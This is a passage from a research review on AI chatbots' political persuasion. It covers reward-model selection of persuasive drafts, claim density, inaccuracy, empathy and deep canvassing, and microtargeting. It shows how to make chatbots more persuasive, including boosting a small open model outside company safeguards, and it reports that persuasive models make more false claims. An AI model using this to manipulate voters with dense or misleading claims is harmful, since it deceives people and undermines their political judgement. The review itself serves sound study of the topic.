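Even if the gap between conversation and static text is real, it may not come from the back-and-forth. Seven turns of conversation contain far more than 200 words, and nobody in the UK study read a static text as long as a full conversation, so the difference in length could explain the gap. Still, a chatbot that can reply to a person's actual objection should do better than one that has to guess it.

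### What size and training add

Larger models were generally more persuasive in the UK experiments, with each tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model associated with a gain of 1.6 points. The relationship was clearest among open models that Hackenburg's team had given identical conversational training. Among commercial models, which developers train using their own undisclosed methods, size made no reliable difference.

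OpenAI released one version of GPT-4o in August 2024 and another in March 2025, and the researchers assume they are the same size. The later version was 3.5 points more persuasive in a direct comparison. A model with a hundred times the computing of the largest current ones would gain only 3.2 points, based on the study's trend line. So something in OpenAI's further training, which presumably had nothing to do with politics, increased persuasiveness more than that much extra computing would be expected to.

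The team then trained chatbots specifically to persuade. Their more successful method used a reward model, which picks the most promising of the chatbot's draft replies at each turn. To build it, they took 56,283 persuasive conversations with GPT-4o, along with each person's opinion before and after, and trained a second copy of GPT-4o to predict from any point in a conversation how persuasive it would turn out to be. The reward model chose from 12 drafts in the second experiment and 20 in the third.

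Suppose someone objects that a rent cap will drive landlords out of the market. One draft reply concedes that the worry is reasonable, another cites building figures from three cities with caps, and a third asks about the person's own landlord. If the reward model predicts that these drafts will shift the person's opinion by 4, 7 and 3 points, the person sees the building figures and never learns that there were other drafts. This selection requires no change to the chatbot, because the chatbot already writes something slightly different each time.

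This also shows when the method should work. If the scores of the drafts follow a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, the best of *n* drafts lies above the average draft by

gain ≈ *c<sub>n</sub>* × *s*, with *c*<sub>12</sub> ≈ 1.63 and *c*<sub>20</sub> ≈ 1.87

The gain in actual persuasion is smaller because the predictions are imperfect. Going from 12 drafts to 20 adds little, but doubling the variety among drafts doubles the gain. Consistent with this, selection added 2.3 points for the open Llama models but only about 0.6 on average for commercial ones. The researchers suspect that commercial models write more uniform drafts, which gives the reward model less variety to choose from.

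Even so, the method raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group with modest resources could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without going through a large company or its safeguards. The team's other method, training models to imitate some 9,000 of the most successful conversations, produced no detectable gain. Giving the chatbot information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point.

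### Eight ways of arguing

In every conversation, Hackenburg and colleagues also chose at random between eight instructions on how to argue.

| Prompt | What it tells the chatbot to do |
|---|---|
| Information | Present a lot of facts and evidence |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the person's views and listen before arguing |
| Storytelling | Share experiences and build a narrative |
| Norms | Show that other people, especially similar ones, agree |
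| Moral reframing | Connect the position to the person's own values |
| Debate | Combine rhetorical techniques from the UK Parliament |
| Mega | Pick freely from all of the above |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible, by any means |

The information prompt shifted opinions the most, by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt, which gave the chatbot no strategy. The second-best prompt beat the basic prompt by 1.4 points. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic prompt. Human campaigners developed deep canvassing for long, non-judgemental conversations on the doorstep. The prompt at best imitates that technique, so its poor result isn't evidence against deep canvassing by people.

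Lin's team, by contrast, let the chatbots argue and then looked for 27 strategies in the transcripts. Vargiu and Nai report that supplying facts was among the best predictors of success, while emotional appeals and explicit calls to vote were less common and less persuasive. David Rand, a senior author of both studies, said in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that models move people by "providing many factual claims that support their side".

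### Counting the claims

The UK team measured information density as the number of fact-checkable claims a chatbot makes in a conversation. "Rents here rose 9 percent last year" would count as one, but "nobody should have to live like this" would not. GPT-4o counted the claims, and its counts correlated closely with those of professional fact-checkers (0.87).

Prompts that produced more claims were also more persuasive, by an average of 0.30 points per additional claim (95 percent interval 0.23 to 0.38). The 500 conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues identified as coming from the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training give a sense of how much this could explain.

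| | Average condition | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims rated inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |
| Inaccurate claims per conversation | about 0.9 | about 6.6 |
| Other claims per conversation | about 4.7 | about 15.5 |

The most persuasive conversations contained 16.5 more claims and shifted opinions by 6.5 points more. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims could account for about 5.0 of those points, or roughly three-quarters, if that rate holds across all 16.5 claims and the claims themselves cause the persuasion.

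The last two rows are approximate because they multiply one average by another. The share of inaccurate claims nearly doubled, but because there were also four times as many claims, a person in one of these conversations saw about seven times as many inaccurate ones. They also saw more than three times as many claims that passed the check.

### Whether the claims do the persuading

Hackenburg's team randomised the prompts, and a prompt that asks for evidence changes more than the number of claims. It may also make replies longer and more expert-sounding, and the chatbot may spend less time on questions. Any of these changes could explain some of the persuasion. The correlation between claims and persuasion across the prompts was 0.76, but with only eight prompts the interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99, so the relationship could be anything from very weak to almost perfect.

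Chen and colleagues gave their models the UK study's information prompt word for word, but averaged over all the models, the instruction to use information did not increase persuasion. In the first experiment, it raised the persuasive effect of Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 by a point or two at most, within the margin of error, and reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 percentage points to 12.7. In the second experiment, GPT-5's effect fell from 20.4 points to 11.0.

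They also had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten strategies. Citing sources and numbers had almost no relationship with how far people moved. Calls to action, such as suggesting that the person phone their state representative, had the strongest relationship. These results are nearly the reverse of what Lin's team found. Neither pattern is good evidence of cause. A chatbot may suggest a phone call only once someone sounds convinced, and it may argue hardest with people who aren't changing their minds, which would make arguing look counterproductive even if it helped.

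Lin and colleagues ran a better test in Canada and Poland by randomly telling some chatbots to avoid facts and evidence. The pro-Poilievre chatbot raised his vote share by 7.2 points when it could use facts and by 2.5 when it could not. For the chatbots supporting Carney and the two Polish candidates, the ban made no detectable difference to vote choice. Chen's team also object that a model barred from mentioning facts may become a worse conversationalist in general.

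The most informative test so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which slowed the chatbots down and compared six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, with human persuaders on ten UK policy questions. The AI models moved opinions by about 13 points on average. Random members of the public moved them by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and elite debaters by 8.3. The canvassers had each held a median of about 10,000 conversations before the study. The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

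Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models wrote 294 words in under a second. So the researchers made some of the chatbots wait as long as a debater and write about as little. Meanwhile, they coached the debaters using the AI that had beaten them. The restricted chatbots' claims per conversation dropped from about 37 to 12, their persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, and they no longer had an advantage over the coached debaters.

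This establishes that speed and volume cause much of the advantage, since the researchers assigned them at random. It doesn't isolate the effect of the claims, because people who talked to the slower chatbot also felt less understood and enjoyed the conversation less, although their sense of how much they had learned fell by nearly twice as much.

The number of claims also can't be the whole explanation for persuasion. At 0.30 points per claim, making 25 fewer claims should have reduced the effect by 7.5 points, but it fell by only 4.2, so each extra claim probably adds less than the one before. The coached debaters made only about 4.6 claims per conversation, judging by the team's reported 54 percent increase, yet they were as persuasive as a slowed chatbot that made 12. They may have chosen better facts, or something else in their replies may have made up the difference.

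It is also unclear why making more claims would be more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues list three possible explanations that their data cannot distinguish. Each claim may persuade a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person, or people may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. The first two are fairly respectable ways to change someone's mind, but the third would work equally well for a bad case.

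### More claims, more mistakes

In the UK study, a version of GPT-4o with web search rated 81 percent of the chatbots' claims as more accurate than not. Its scores agreed well with those of two human fact-checkers, though the humans checked only 198 messages, all by one model.

Models were less accurate when they were more persuasive. With the information prompt, 62 percent of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other prompts. GPT-4.5's accuracy dropped from 70 to 56 percent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 percent in another. The reward model made the Llama models more persuasive but 2.2 percentage points less accurate. A plausible reason is that a model asked for more and more evidence runs out of facts it has learned well and starts using ones it hasn't.

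Inaccuracy seems to be a by-product here, not the source of the persuasion. Hackenburg's team told one Llama model to use made-up information, and it became no more persuasive. This is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points. But across the study as a whole, among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate ones were not more persuasive. The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy isn't inevitable either, since training the models to imitate successful conversations made them 4.9 points more accurate and no less persuasive.

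In Lin's experiments, chatbots that backed right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than those that backed left-leaning ones. This held in every country and across different models, even though all the chatbots had instructions to stick to facts. Vargiu and Nai suggest that the models' knowledge is uneven, giving them better material for one side than for the other. The inaccurate claims did not obviously make the chatbots more persuasive. In the US, the pro-Trump chatbot raised Trump's vote share by slightly less than the pro-Harris chatbot raised hers.

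People are poor at spotting false claims in these conversations. In the contest with human experts, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up. People felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

Fact-checking can also miss misleading messages because, as Rand told AIhub, accurate claims can mislead by omission. A campaign chatbot would pass a fact-check if it correctly told a worried tenant that a rent cap would cover 40,000 homes in her city but left out that hers is too new to qualify.

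### Signatures and donations

Campaigns also want people to act, and findings about how facts change opinions may not apply to actions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had chatbots urge 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to the treatment of pigs. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website, entered their name and email address and submitted the form. Compared with a non-political chat, these conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

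The second experiment compared eight strategies, and this time the prompt to give information about the issue raised petition signing the least, by 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7. The information prompt was again among the best at changing opinions about the petition.

The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most did not also win the most signatures in either experiment. The correlation between opinion change and signatures was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second. These figures are imprecise because there were so few versions, and even the first is compatible with a true correlation of around 0.5. The better evidence that the two processes differ is that opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported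 the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it.

That pattern helps explain why the information prompt did poorly. Someone who already opposes nuclear weapons doesn't need 20 facts about them, but may need a reason to fill in the form today. It also means a chatbot could affect an election without changing anyone's mind, by getting one side's sympathisers to act.

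Information can still help if it is about the action people are asked to take. In the contest with human experts, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a professional canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Claude's instructions were to explain what a donation would concretely achieve. Claude raised the average donation by 21 pence, and the canvassers raised it by 7. Hackenburg and colleagues gave Claude only this strategy, so the result doesn't show that this kind of information works better than the alternatives.

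### How long the change lasts

When the UK team contacted participants again a month later, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's original effect remained. In Lin's US experiment, about a third remained. The contest with human experts has the longest follow-up, at five to ten months. By then the AI models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

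Survey participants may tell researchers what they think the researchers want to hear. This is a real risk here, because people in Lin's experiments knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). But some of the change lasted ten months, and few people would keep up a polite pretence for that long, so at least some of it was genuine. Most of the change had gone by then, though, and the effect on donations had vanished by the time the researchers gave people a second £1 and asked again, about four and a half months later.

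## What empathy adds to political persuasion

The chatbots in these experiments often sounded sympathetic, but they also supplied facts and arguments, so the results don't show what the sympathy contributed. Few experiments have kept the argument the same and changed only the speaker's manner. More often, researchers compare a whole empathic conversation, including its stories and arguments, with an unrelated chat or none at all. These whole conversations do change opinions. But when researchers have varied only the listening, people have liked the speaker more, but their opinions on the issue haven't changed any further.

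### Deep canvassing by human campaigners

In deep canvassing, a campaigner asks for a voter's opinion on a contested issue, listens without criticising, exchanges personal stories with the voter and invites them to take someone else's perspective. In *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation*, Kalla and Broockman (2020) argue for this method using research on why people resist persuasion. Changing your mind means admitting you were wrong, and it can feel like giving in to manipulation. If a canvasser points out that immigrants are a small share of the population, a voter can answer that they still compete for jobs. A story is harder to rebut, and conceding a point should be less humiliating in front of someone who has listened without judging.

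In the months before the 2018 midterm elections, Kalla and Broockman tested whether exchanging personal stories could change voters' attitudes to unauthorised immigrants. Canvassers in Tennessee and California had one of three conversations with each household, assigned at random. In the full version, the canvasser talked about immigrants they knew, asked about a time when someone had shown the voter compassion, corrected common misconceptions and argued for more inclusive policies. A shorter version kept the corrections and arguments but left out the stories. The control group had a one-minute chat about something else.

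A week later, the full conversation had raised support for inclusive policies by 0.11 standard deviations and reduced prejudice by 0.07. After three to six months, the effect on policy views was still 0.08. Across the follow-up surveys, voters strongly supported 33 percent of the policies on average, compared with 29 percent in the control group. The shorter version, which resembles an ordinary political canvass, had no detectable effect. These averages include everyone who opened the door and gave their name, even if they then ended the conversation, so the effect on those who stayed was larger.

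The experiment shows that the full conversation as a whole matters, but not which part of it is responsible for the effect. The canvassers' empathy may explain it, but the full conversations also lasted longer, at 11 minutes on average compared with 5 for the shorter ones, and dropping the stories also removed much of the listening.

Kalla and Broockman (2023), in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, tested canvassing conversations without the prompts that ask voters to recall a parallel experience of their own, and the effects were no weaker. Conversations in which voters only heard about the experience of someone from the group in question still reduced prejudice durably. So the voter's own story, which gives a canvasser the most to listen to, doesn't seem to be necessary.

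### Varying the listening on its own

Santoro, Broockman and colleagues (2025), in *Listen for a change?*, tested listening directly. They arranged video conversations of about ten minutes between trained canvassers and 1,485 Americans on the subject of unauthorised immigration. Chance decided whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant. Chance also decided, separately, whether the canvasser practised high-quality, non-judgemental listening. This gives four groups, from which the researchers can calculate how much listening adds to the story:

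added persuasion = (*y*<sub>story + listening</sub> − *y*<sub>listening</sub>) − (*y*<sub>story</sub> − *y*<sub>neither</sub>)

Each *y* is a group's average attitude after the conversation. The first bracket is the effect of the story when the canvasser listens well, and the second is its effect when the canvasser doesn't.

The story reduced prejudice and changed policy attitudes, and these effects were still present five weeks later. It was just as persuasive without the listening, although listening improved people's opinion of the canvasser and made them think harder about the conversation. According to Aharon's (2025) summary of the research, *Does Listening Really Change Minds?*, listening also made them less defensive.

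This is the strongest evidence on the question because the sample was large, the conversations were real and the design separates two things that deep canvassing normally combines. But the participants had already agreed to talk, whereas voters approached at home can refuse. The canvassers who didn't practise high-quality listening were still trained professionals, so the experiment has little bearing on what happens when a campaigner is rude.

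Itzchakov, Navon and colleagues (2025), in *Harmony in Political Discourse?*, found a similar split using a weaker method. In three studies with nearly 1,400 people in total, participants recalled or imagined a conversation with a supporter of the opposing party, and the researchers varied how well that person listened. Good listening made participants feel more open-minded but did not change their political attitudes. In the first study, however, the researchers measured attitudes by asking participants how they felt about the other party's supporters, so that result doesn't show whether listening changes views on policy.

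### Chatbots as deep canvassers

Chatbots can follow a deep canvassing script at very little cost, and several teams have used them this way. In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues randomly assigned 1,108 US adults to discuss either immigration or smartphones with a chatbot. Both conversations had the same structure, so a pleasant chat with an AI could not by itself explain the difference in results. The immigration conversation reduced prejudice by 0.12 standard deviations and raised support for pro-immigration policies by 0.14. Five weeks later, in the middle of the 2024 election campaign, prejudice was still 2.56 points lower on a 100-point scale.

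The researchers then searched the transcripts for features associated with the largest changes. The best predictor was a sequence in which the chatbot asked about the participant's experience of immigration, the participant acknowledged having none, and the chatbot told a concrete story about an immigrant. Exchanges that only supplied information did not predict change.

This fits the experiments with human canvassers, in which the story also produced the effect. But nobody randomised who heard a story, and people who readily admit having no experience of a subject may be easier to persuade anyway. The finding is also in tension with the UK research linking persuasion to the number of factual claims. Prejudice towards a group may respond to different material than views on economic policy, though no experiment here compares the two.

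A story like this can make the voter feel empathy for the immigrant, whereas simulated empathy is what the chatbot appears to feel for the voter. A campaign could tell a moving story in a businesslike tone, or it could respond warmly to everything the voter says and tell no story. Judging by the experiment on listening, the first approach would change more minds.

In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o a fuller set of empathic instructions. They told it to draw out the participant's values, validate them, build common ground or tell simulated personal stories, and then argue for transgender rights in terms of those values, a form of personalisation. One participant said they had at first been uncomfortable with transgender acquaintances but had grown used to them. The chatbot called the early unease understandable and welcomed the change, then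 moved on to fairness and bathroom policy. Because the chatbot combined sympathy with argument, the experiment can't separate their effects.

Compared with a control group that had no conversation, people who talked to the chatbot felt 4 to 5 points warmer towards transgender people on a 100-point scale. Their support for transgender rights was 0.09 to 0.13 standard deviations higher, and their stated willingness to act, for example by signing a petition, was 0.23 to 0.28 standard deviations higher.

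These figures are less certain because about 12 percent of the people assigned to the chatbot left before answering the final questions, compared with 1.5 percent of the control group. Suppose that half the people in each group support transgender rights, and that 12 of every 100 people in the chatbot group, all of them opponents, quit when the chatbot raises the subject. Support among those who remain would be 50 out of 88, or 57 percent, although nobody had changed their mind. The effects remained when Crabtree's team adjusted for people's earlier feelings and other characteristics. Under worst-case assumptions about who had left, only the effect on willingness to act stayed above zero.

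More than half of the remaining participants did not return for the follow-up a week later. The team conclude that the effects had faded, which is right for two of the measures. In their most fully adjusted estimates, the effect on willingness to act fell from 0.23 standard deviations to 0.04, and the effect on warmth fell from 3.9 points to 1.7. But the effect on attitudes barely changed, from 0.088 straight after the conversation to 0.087 a week later. It may have lasted, but too few people returned to be sure, and the margin of error had grown to include zero.

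| | Comparison group | Effect at first measurement (standard deviations) | Effect at last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalla and Broockman: canvassers on immigration | One-minute chat about something else | Policy 0.11, prejudice 0.07, after a week | Policy 0.08, prejudice 0.05, after three to six months |
| Costello and colleagues: chatbot on immigration | Matched chat about smartphones | Policy 0.14, prejudice 0.12 | Prejudice 2.56 points out of 100, after five weeks |
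| Crabtree and colleagues: chatbot on transgender rights | No conversation | Attitudes 0.09 to 0.13 | Attitudes 0.09 to 0.19 after a week, but uncertain |

Concluding from the first column of effects that chatbots do as well as human canvassers would be unfair to the canvassers. Their averages include people who ended the conversation on the doorstep, while the chatbots talked to people who had already sat down to take a survey.

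Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents*, built an agent closer to ELIZA. It detects the topic of a social media message and replies with either information or a story about someone else's experience, both pre-written for an earlier campaign by transgender people's allies. After statistical adjustment, the agent appeared to reduce prejudice against transgender people. But dropout was again uneven, and the range of effects compatible with that dropout includes zero. Of the three automated versions, Costello's has the firmest evidence of a lasting effect, though that study also tested the conversation as a whole.

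### Warmer towards opponents, no closer on the issue

Hruschka and Appel, in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, came much closer to varying empathic style alone. In two experiments, they asked 1,035 Americans for their opinions on gun regulation, energy policy, the budget deficit and US involvement in the war in Ukraine. A chatbot based on GPT-4o-mini then argued against each person on the issue where their view was most extreme. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

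One version of the chatbot argued bluntly. Another acknowledged the person's view, hedged its own claims and ended each message with active listening, such as a question. The blunt version might tell an opponent of rent caps, "Caps don't drive landlords away. That's simply wrong." The listening version might write, "I can see why you'd worry about landlords selling up. Some cities have kept building under a cap, though. What have you noticed where you live?" A control group chatted about firefighters.

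People rated the listening chatbot 3.5 standard deviations higher than the blunt one for how well it listened, a very large difference. The table shows the listening chatbot's effects on political views and feelings, also in standard deviations.

| Listening chatbot compared with | Less extreme view on the issue | Better opinion of opponents' character | Warmer feelings towards opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
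| Chat about firefighters | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Blunt chatbot | No clear difference | 0.31 | 0.55 |

Arguing with the blunt chatbot moderated people's views by 0.28 standard deviations compared with the control group. Listening to people made no detectable difference to this effect. The effects of the blunt and listening chatbots differed by about 0.04 standard deviations, which is well within chance, though the data can't rule out a true difference of up to 0.2.

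The listening chatbot made participants feel warmer towards other people who disagreed with them, whom they rated on traits such as selfishness and intelligence. It also made participants more willing to talk to such a person in future. Warmth was 0.55 higher after the listening chatbot than after the blunt one, but only 0.23 higher than after the chat about firefighters. More than half of the 0.55 gap therefore arose because the blunt chatbot made people colder.

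Hruschka and Appel's comparison mixes empathy with ordinary politeness. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) separates the two with a rating scale on which a polite chatbot that ignores a user's concerns scores low for empathy. Hruschka and Appel did not test such a chatbot, so politeness alone might have produced the warmer feelings. They also measured everything right after the conversation, so it is unknown how long the warmth lasted.

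Style matters less in some settings. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) had people argue for their own side against either a collaborative or an adversarial chatbot. The gap between their feelings towards allies and opponents narrowed by 0.27 standard deviations with the collaborative chatbot and 0.34 with the adversarial one, a difference that could easily be chance. The collaborative chatbot had an advantage only when people had to argue against their own view. That task is difficult, and the adversarial chatbot may have made it harder to take the other side seriously.

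Opinions can also move while feelings about opponents stay much the same. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) tested a chatbot instructed to bring people towards the middle position on US support for Ukraine. The chatbot reduced polarisation on the issue by about 20 percentage points, and some of the effect remained a month later. Most measures of hostility barely changed, although people said they understood the other side better. The comparison may somewhat overstate the persuasive chatbot's effect, because the control chatbot was instructed to make people feel validated and more confident in their existing view, which could have widened the gap between the groups.

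Given this and the results on listening, it is risky to treat reduced hostility as a sign of persuasion. A voter who stops thinking of her opponents as selfish may get along better with them and still vote as she did before.

### Trust and donations

Charity appeals show a similar gap between what people feel about a chatbot and what they do. In one online experiment with 344 people, a fundraising chatbot's expressed attitude affected how much people trusted it but not how much they gave. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) found that people trusted pessimistic chatbots less but tended to donate more after talking to them. A pessimistic appeal may make the need seem greater even as it makes the chatbot less likable.

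The donor's own empathy may still matter to giving. In the experiment with 344 people, those who felt more empathy in response to the appeal tended to give more, as did those who thought the chatbot was competent. Neither correlation proves cause. Both fit the story experiments better than they fit the idea that a chatbot persuades people by showing them sympathy. Giving to charity is also different from voting, and most people don't start with a partisan reason to refuse.

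### Why a warmer conversation may persuade no better

Most of these results fit the idea that empathy makes people like a speaker more without changing their minds. Santoro's canvassers got better ratings when they listened, and Hruschka and Appel's chatbot increased people's desire to talk to it again by 1.35 standard deviations, but neither became detectably more persuasive.

In a second experiment, Walter presented the same arguments on immigration through a chatbot, through human persuaders who could earn a bonus, or as text to read. All three formats reduced polarisation by about 10 percentage points. People enjoyed the chatbot most and felt that it addressed their concerns best, but neither reaction predicted who changed their mind once Walter controlled for how much people had learned and how far they trusted the source. Trust did predict change, so enjoyment could matter indirectly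 if it leads to trust. But people may also trust a source more because its argument convinced them, and Walter's data can't separate the two explanations.

A more hopeful theory for persuaders is that empathy lowers people's resistance, which makes them more likely to change their views. There is good evidence that empathy lowers resistance. Listening reduced defensiveness in the video conversations, and Hruschka and Appel found that it increased intellectual humility, people's willingness to recognise the limits of what they know, by 0.26 standard deviations. But there is little evidence that this changes people's views. In Hruschka and Appel's second experiment, humility accounted for a shift of only 0.04 points on a 0-to-5 scale of extremity.

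Perhaps a story lowers resistance so well by itself that listening adds nothing more. That could explain the result with human canvassers. But Hruschka and Appel's chatbots used arguments, which people find easier to resist than stories, and listening made no detectable difference there either. Another possible explanation is that an open-minded person thinks harder about the message and notices its weaknesses as well as its strengths.

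The possibility that empathy keeps people in the conversation is much harder to judge, because most of these experiments could not have detected it. Santoro's conversations lasted about ten minutes with or without good listening, and Hruschka and Appel required everyone to send at least six messages. Yet a campaign's total effect depends on who stays:

average effect = share who stay × effect on those who stay

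Suppose that a warm chatbot and a cold one each move the voters who stay in the conversation by 3 points, but 80 percent stay with the warm one and 50 percent with the cold one. The average effect across all voters is 2.4 points for the warm chatbot and 1.5 for the cold one, even though warmth doesn't make the argument more persuasive.

The limited evidence is mixed. People were eager to talk to the listening chatbot again, which suggests that it would hold their attention better. But in the large UK study, the deep canvassing prompt persuaded less than the basic one even though participants could leave after two exchanges. Those participants were paid for their time, however, unlike voters who receive an unexpected text from a campaign. A fair test would give both chatbots the same arguments, let people leave whenever they liked, and count everyone who received the first message.

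## Adapting political messages to individual people

A campaign that knows something about a voter can change what it argues as well as how sympathetic it sounds. It might offer a tenant a cap on rent increases and tell her landlord about a tax break for repairs. This is personalisation, adapting a message to information about its recipient, and in campaigns it is usually called microtargeting. The consulting firm Cambridge Analytica made it notorious in 2016 by using Facebook data on 50 million voters to target advertisements in the US presidential election. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) notes that the firm's claims of success were probably exaggerated. A language model can write a new advertisement for every voter, where human writers could produce only a few versions of each.

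The information used to adapt a message can come from a profile the campaign already holds, traits that software infers from a person's writing and online activity, a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, or sensors on the body. Most experiments on political opinion have used ready-made profiles or personality questionnaires, and the gains in persuasion over a good general message have been small or undetectable.

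### Profiles supplied in advance

The usual method is to paste facts about the person into the model's instructions. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, tested this with GPT-4 on 8,587 Americans. They used the system prompt to tell the model to choose its arguments, tone and style to suit the individual, without revealing that it had information about them. In a second instruction, they listed one to nine facts about the person, such as age, religion, occupation and party, and asked for about 200 words in favour of a policy. Campaigns can find many of these facts in voter databases.

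The model processes the profile as more text and relies on what its training has associated with people of that description. If asked to promote a rent cap to a churchgoing conservative of 68, it might write about widows who can no longer afford to live in the parish where they raised their children. For a liberal graduate of 24, it might write about landlords' profits and the impossibility of saving for a home. Either message could be badly misjudged, for example if the churchgoer owns flats and rents them out. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that a model may have an inaccurate picture of a group, or reduce a wide range of opinions to one typical view, and so write something stereotyped or off-putting.

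### Traits inferred from what people write

Software can also estimate traits that nobody has recorded. It learns which words, likes or purchases go with which questionnaire answers, then applies those patterns to people who never took the questionnaire. Simchon's team cite research in which software used 300 Facebook likes to estimate someone's personality more accurately than their spouse did.

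A prompt can give the writing model the estimate as a short phrase. For example, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, asked ChatGPT for an iPhone advertisement for someone "reserved and quiet". They also had it write five appeals for climate action, each for people who care especially about one moral value. The loyalty appeal emphasized standing up for community and country, while the fairness appeal emphasized the harm to poor communities. Participants who cared more about loyalty, fairness or authority tended to find the matching appeal more persuasive. The researchers found no such pattern for care or purity.

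Simchon and colleagues concentrated on openness to experience, a personality trait that includes a liking for novelty. They took real political advertisements from Facebook and had language models rewrite each one for people high or low in openness. Another program scored the openness of each text, which let the researchers calculate how badly it suited each reader:

mismatch = | *z*(reader's openness) − *z*(advertisement's openness) |

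Here *z* is the number of standard deviations a score is above or below average. Each extra unit of mismatch lowered persuasiveness ratings, on a five-point scale, by 0.07 to 0.08 points for the original advertisements and by 0.03 for ChatGPT's versions. In a simulation, going from a typical mismatch to a perfect match led 2,490 more people per 100,000 to rate the message above the midpoint. Someone can rate an advertisement as persuasive and still vote the other way, though Simchon's team describe these additional people as persuaded.

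Both teams measured participants' traits with questionnaires, so neither tested tailoring based on traits inferred from online activity. Errors in the inferred traits would weaken the effect. If an inferred trait had a correlation of 0.4 with the true trait, matching messages to it would bring roughly 40 percent of the benefit of matching them to the true trait.

Telling people about the tailoring doesn't seem to undo its effect. Matz's team told some participants that an AI had written the advertisements to suit different personalities, and the preference for matching ones largely persisted. In three studies, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues added pop-up warnings to personality-matched political advertisements, and the warnings failed to eliminate the persuasive advantage of matching (*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, 2025).

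### Why the 2024 studies disagreed

Matz's and Simchon's teams concluded that AI tailoring works, but Hackenburg and Margetts found no advantage. Much of the disagreement comes from what they compared tailored messages with. Simchon's team, and Matz's in their political experiments, compared messages that suited the reader with messages that suited someone else. Hackenburg and Margetts also tested a message that GPT-4 wrote to be as persuasive as possible without knowing anything about the reader. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message shifted support.

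| Policy | Best general message | Tailored to the reader | Tailored to the wrong traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

On average across the four policies, the correctly tailored messages did not differ reliably from the wrongly tailored or general ones. Using more facts about the reader made no detectable difference either. On NATO, the correctly tailored message beat the wrongly tailored one by 4.7 points but did 2.8 points worse than the general message. Without the general message for comparison, the NATO result would have suggested that microtargeting works.

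Tailoring messages to different groups can persuade less than sending everyone the best single message. Suppose an argument about predictable bills moves younger voters 8 points towards a rent cap and older voters 7 points. An argument about saving for a home moves younger voters 5 points and older voters 1, and an argument about keeping lifelong neighbours does the reverse. Matching the home and neighbour arguments to age moves both groups 5 points, while mismatching them moves both groups 1 point, but the campaign would have done better to talk to everyone about bills. Tailoring beats the best single message only when different people respond best to different arguments, and Hackenburg and Margetts cite earlier research suggesting that this is rare in politics.

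The teams also measured different things. Hackenburg and Margetts asked about support for the policy, while Matz's and Simchon's participants mostly rated the messages. In one of Matz's experiments, each person saw one climate speech, written to appeal to either fairness or loyalty. People rated the speech higher when it suited their politics, but the researchers detected no increase in how much people were willing to donate.

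Teeny and Matz offered two other explanations in a published response: GPT-4 had barely personalised its messages, and demographic facts reveal less about a person than psychological traits do. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts accept that the personalisation was weak. They reject the complaint about demographics because party, race and age strongly shape political attitudes and are the facts campaigns have. Richer psychological data might still work better, but an experiment to show that would have to compare the tailored message with the best general one, which is what a campaign would otherwise send.

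### Tailoring in debates and conversations

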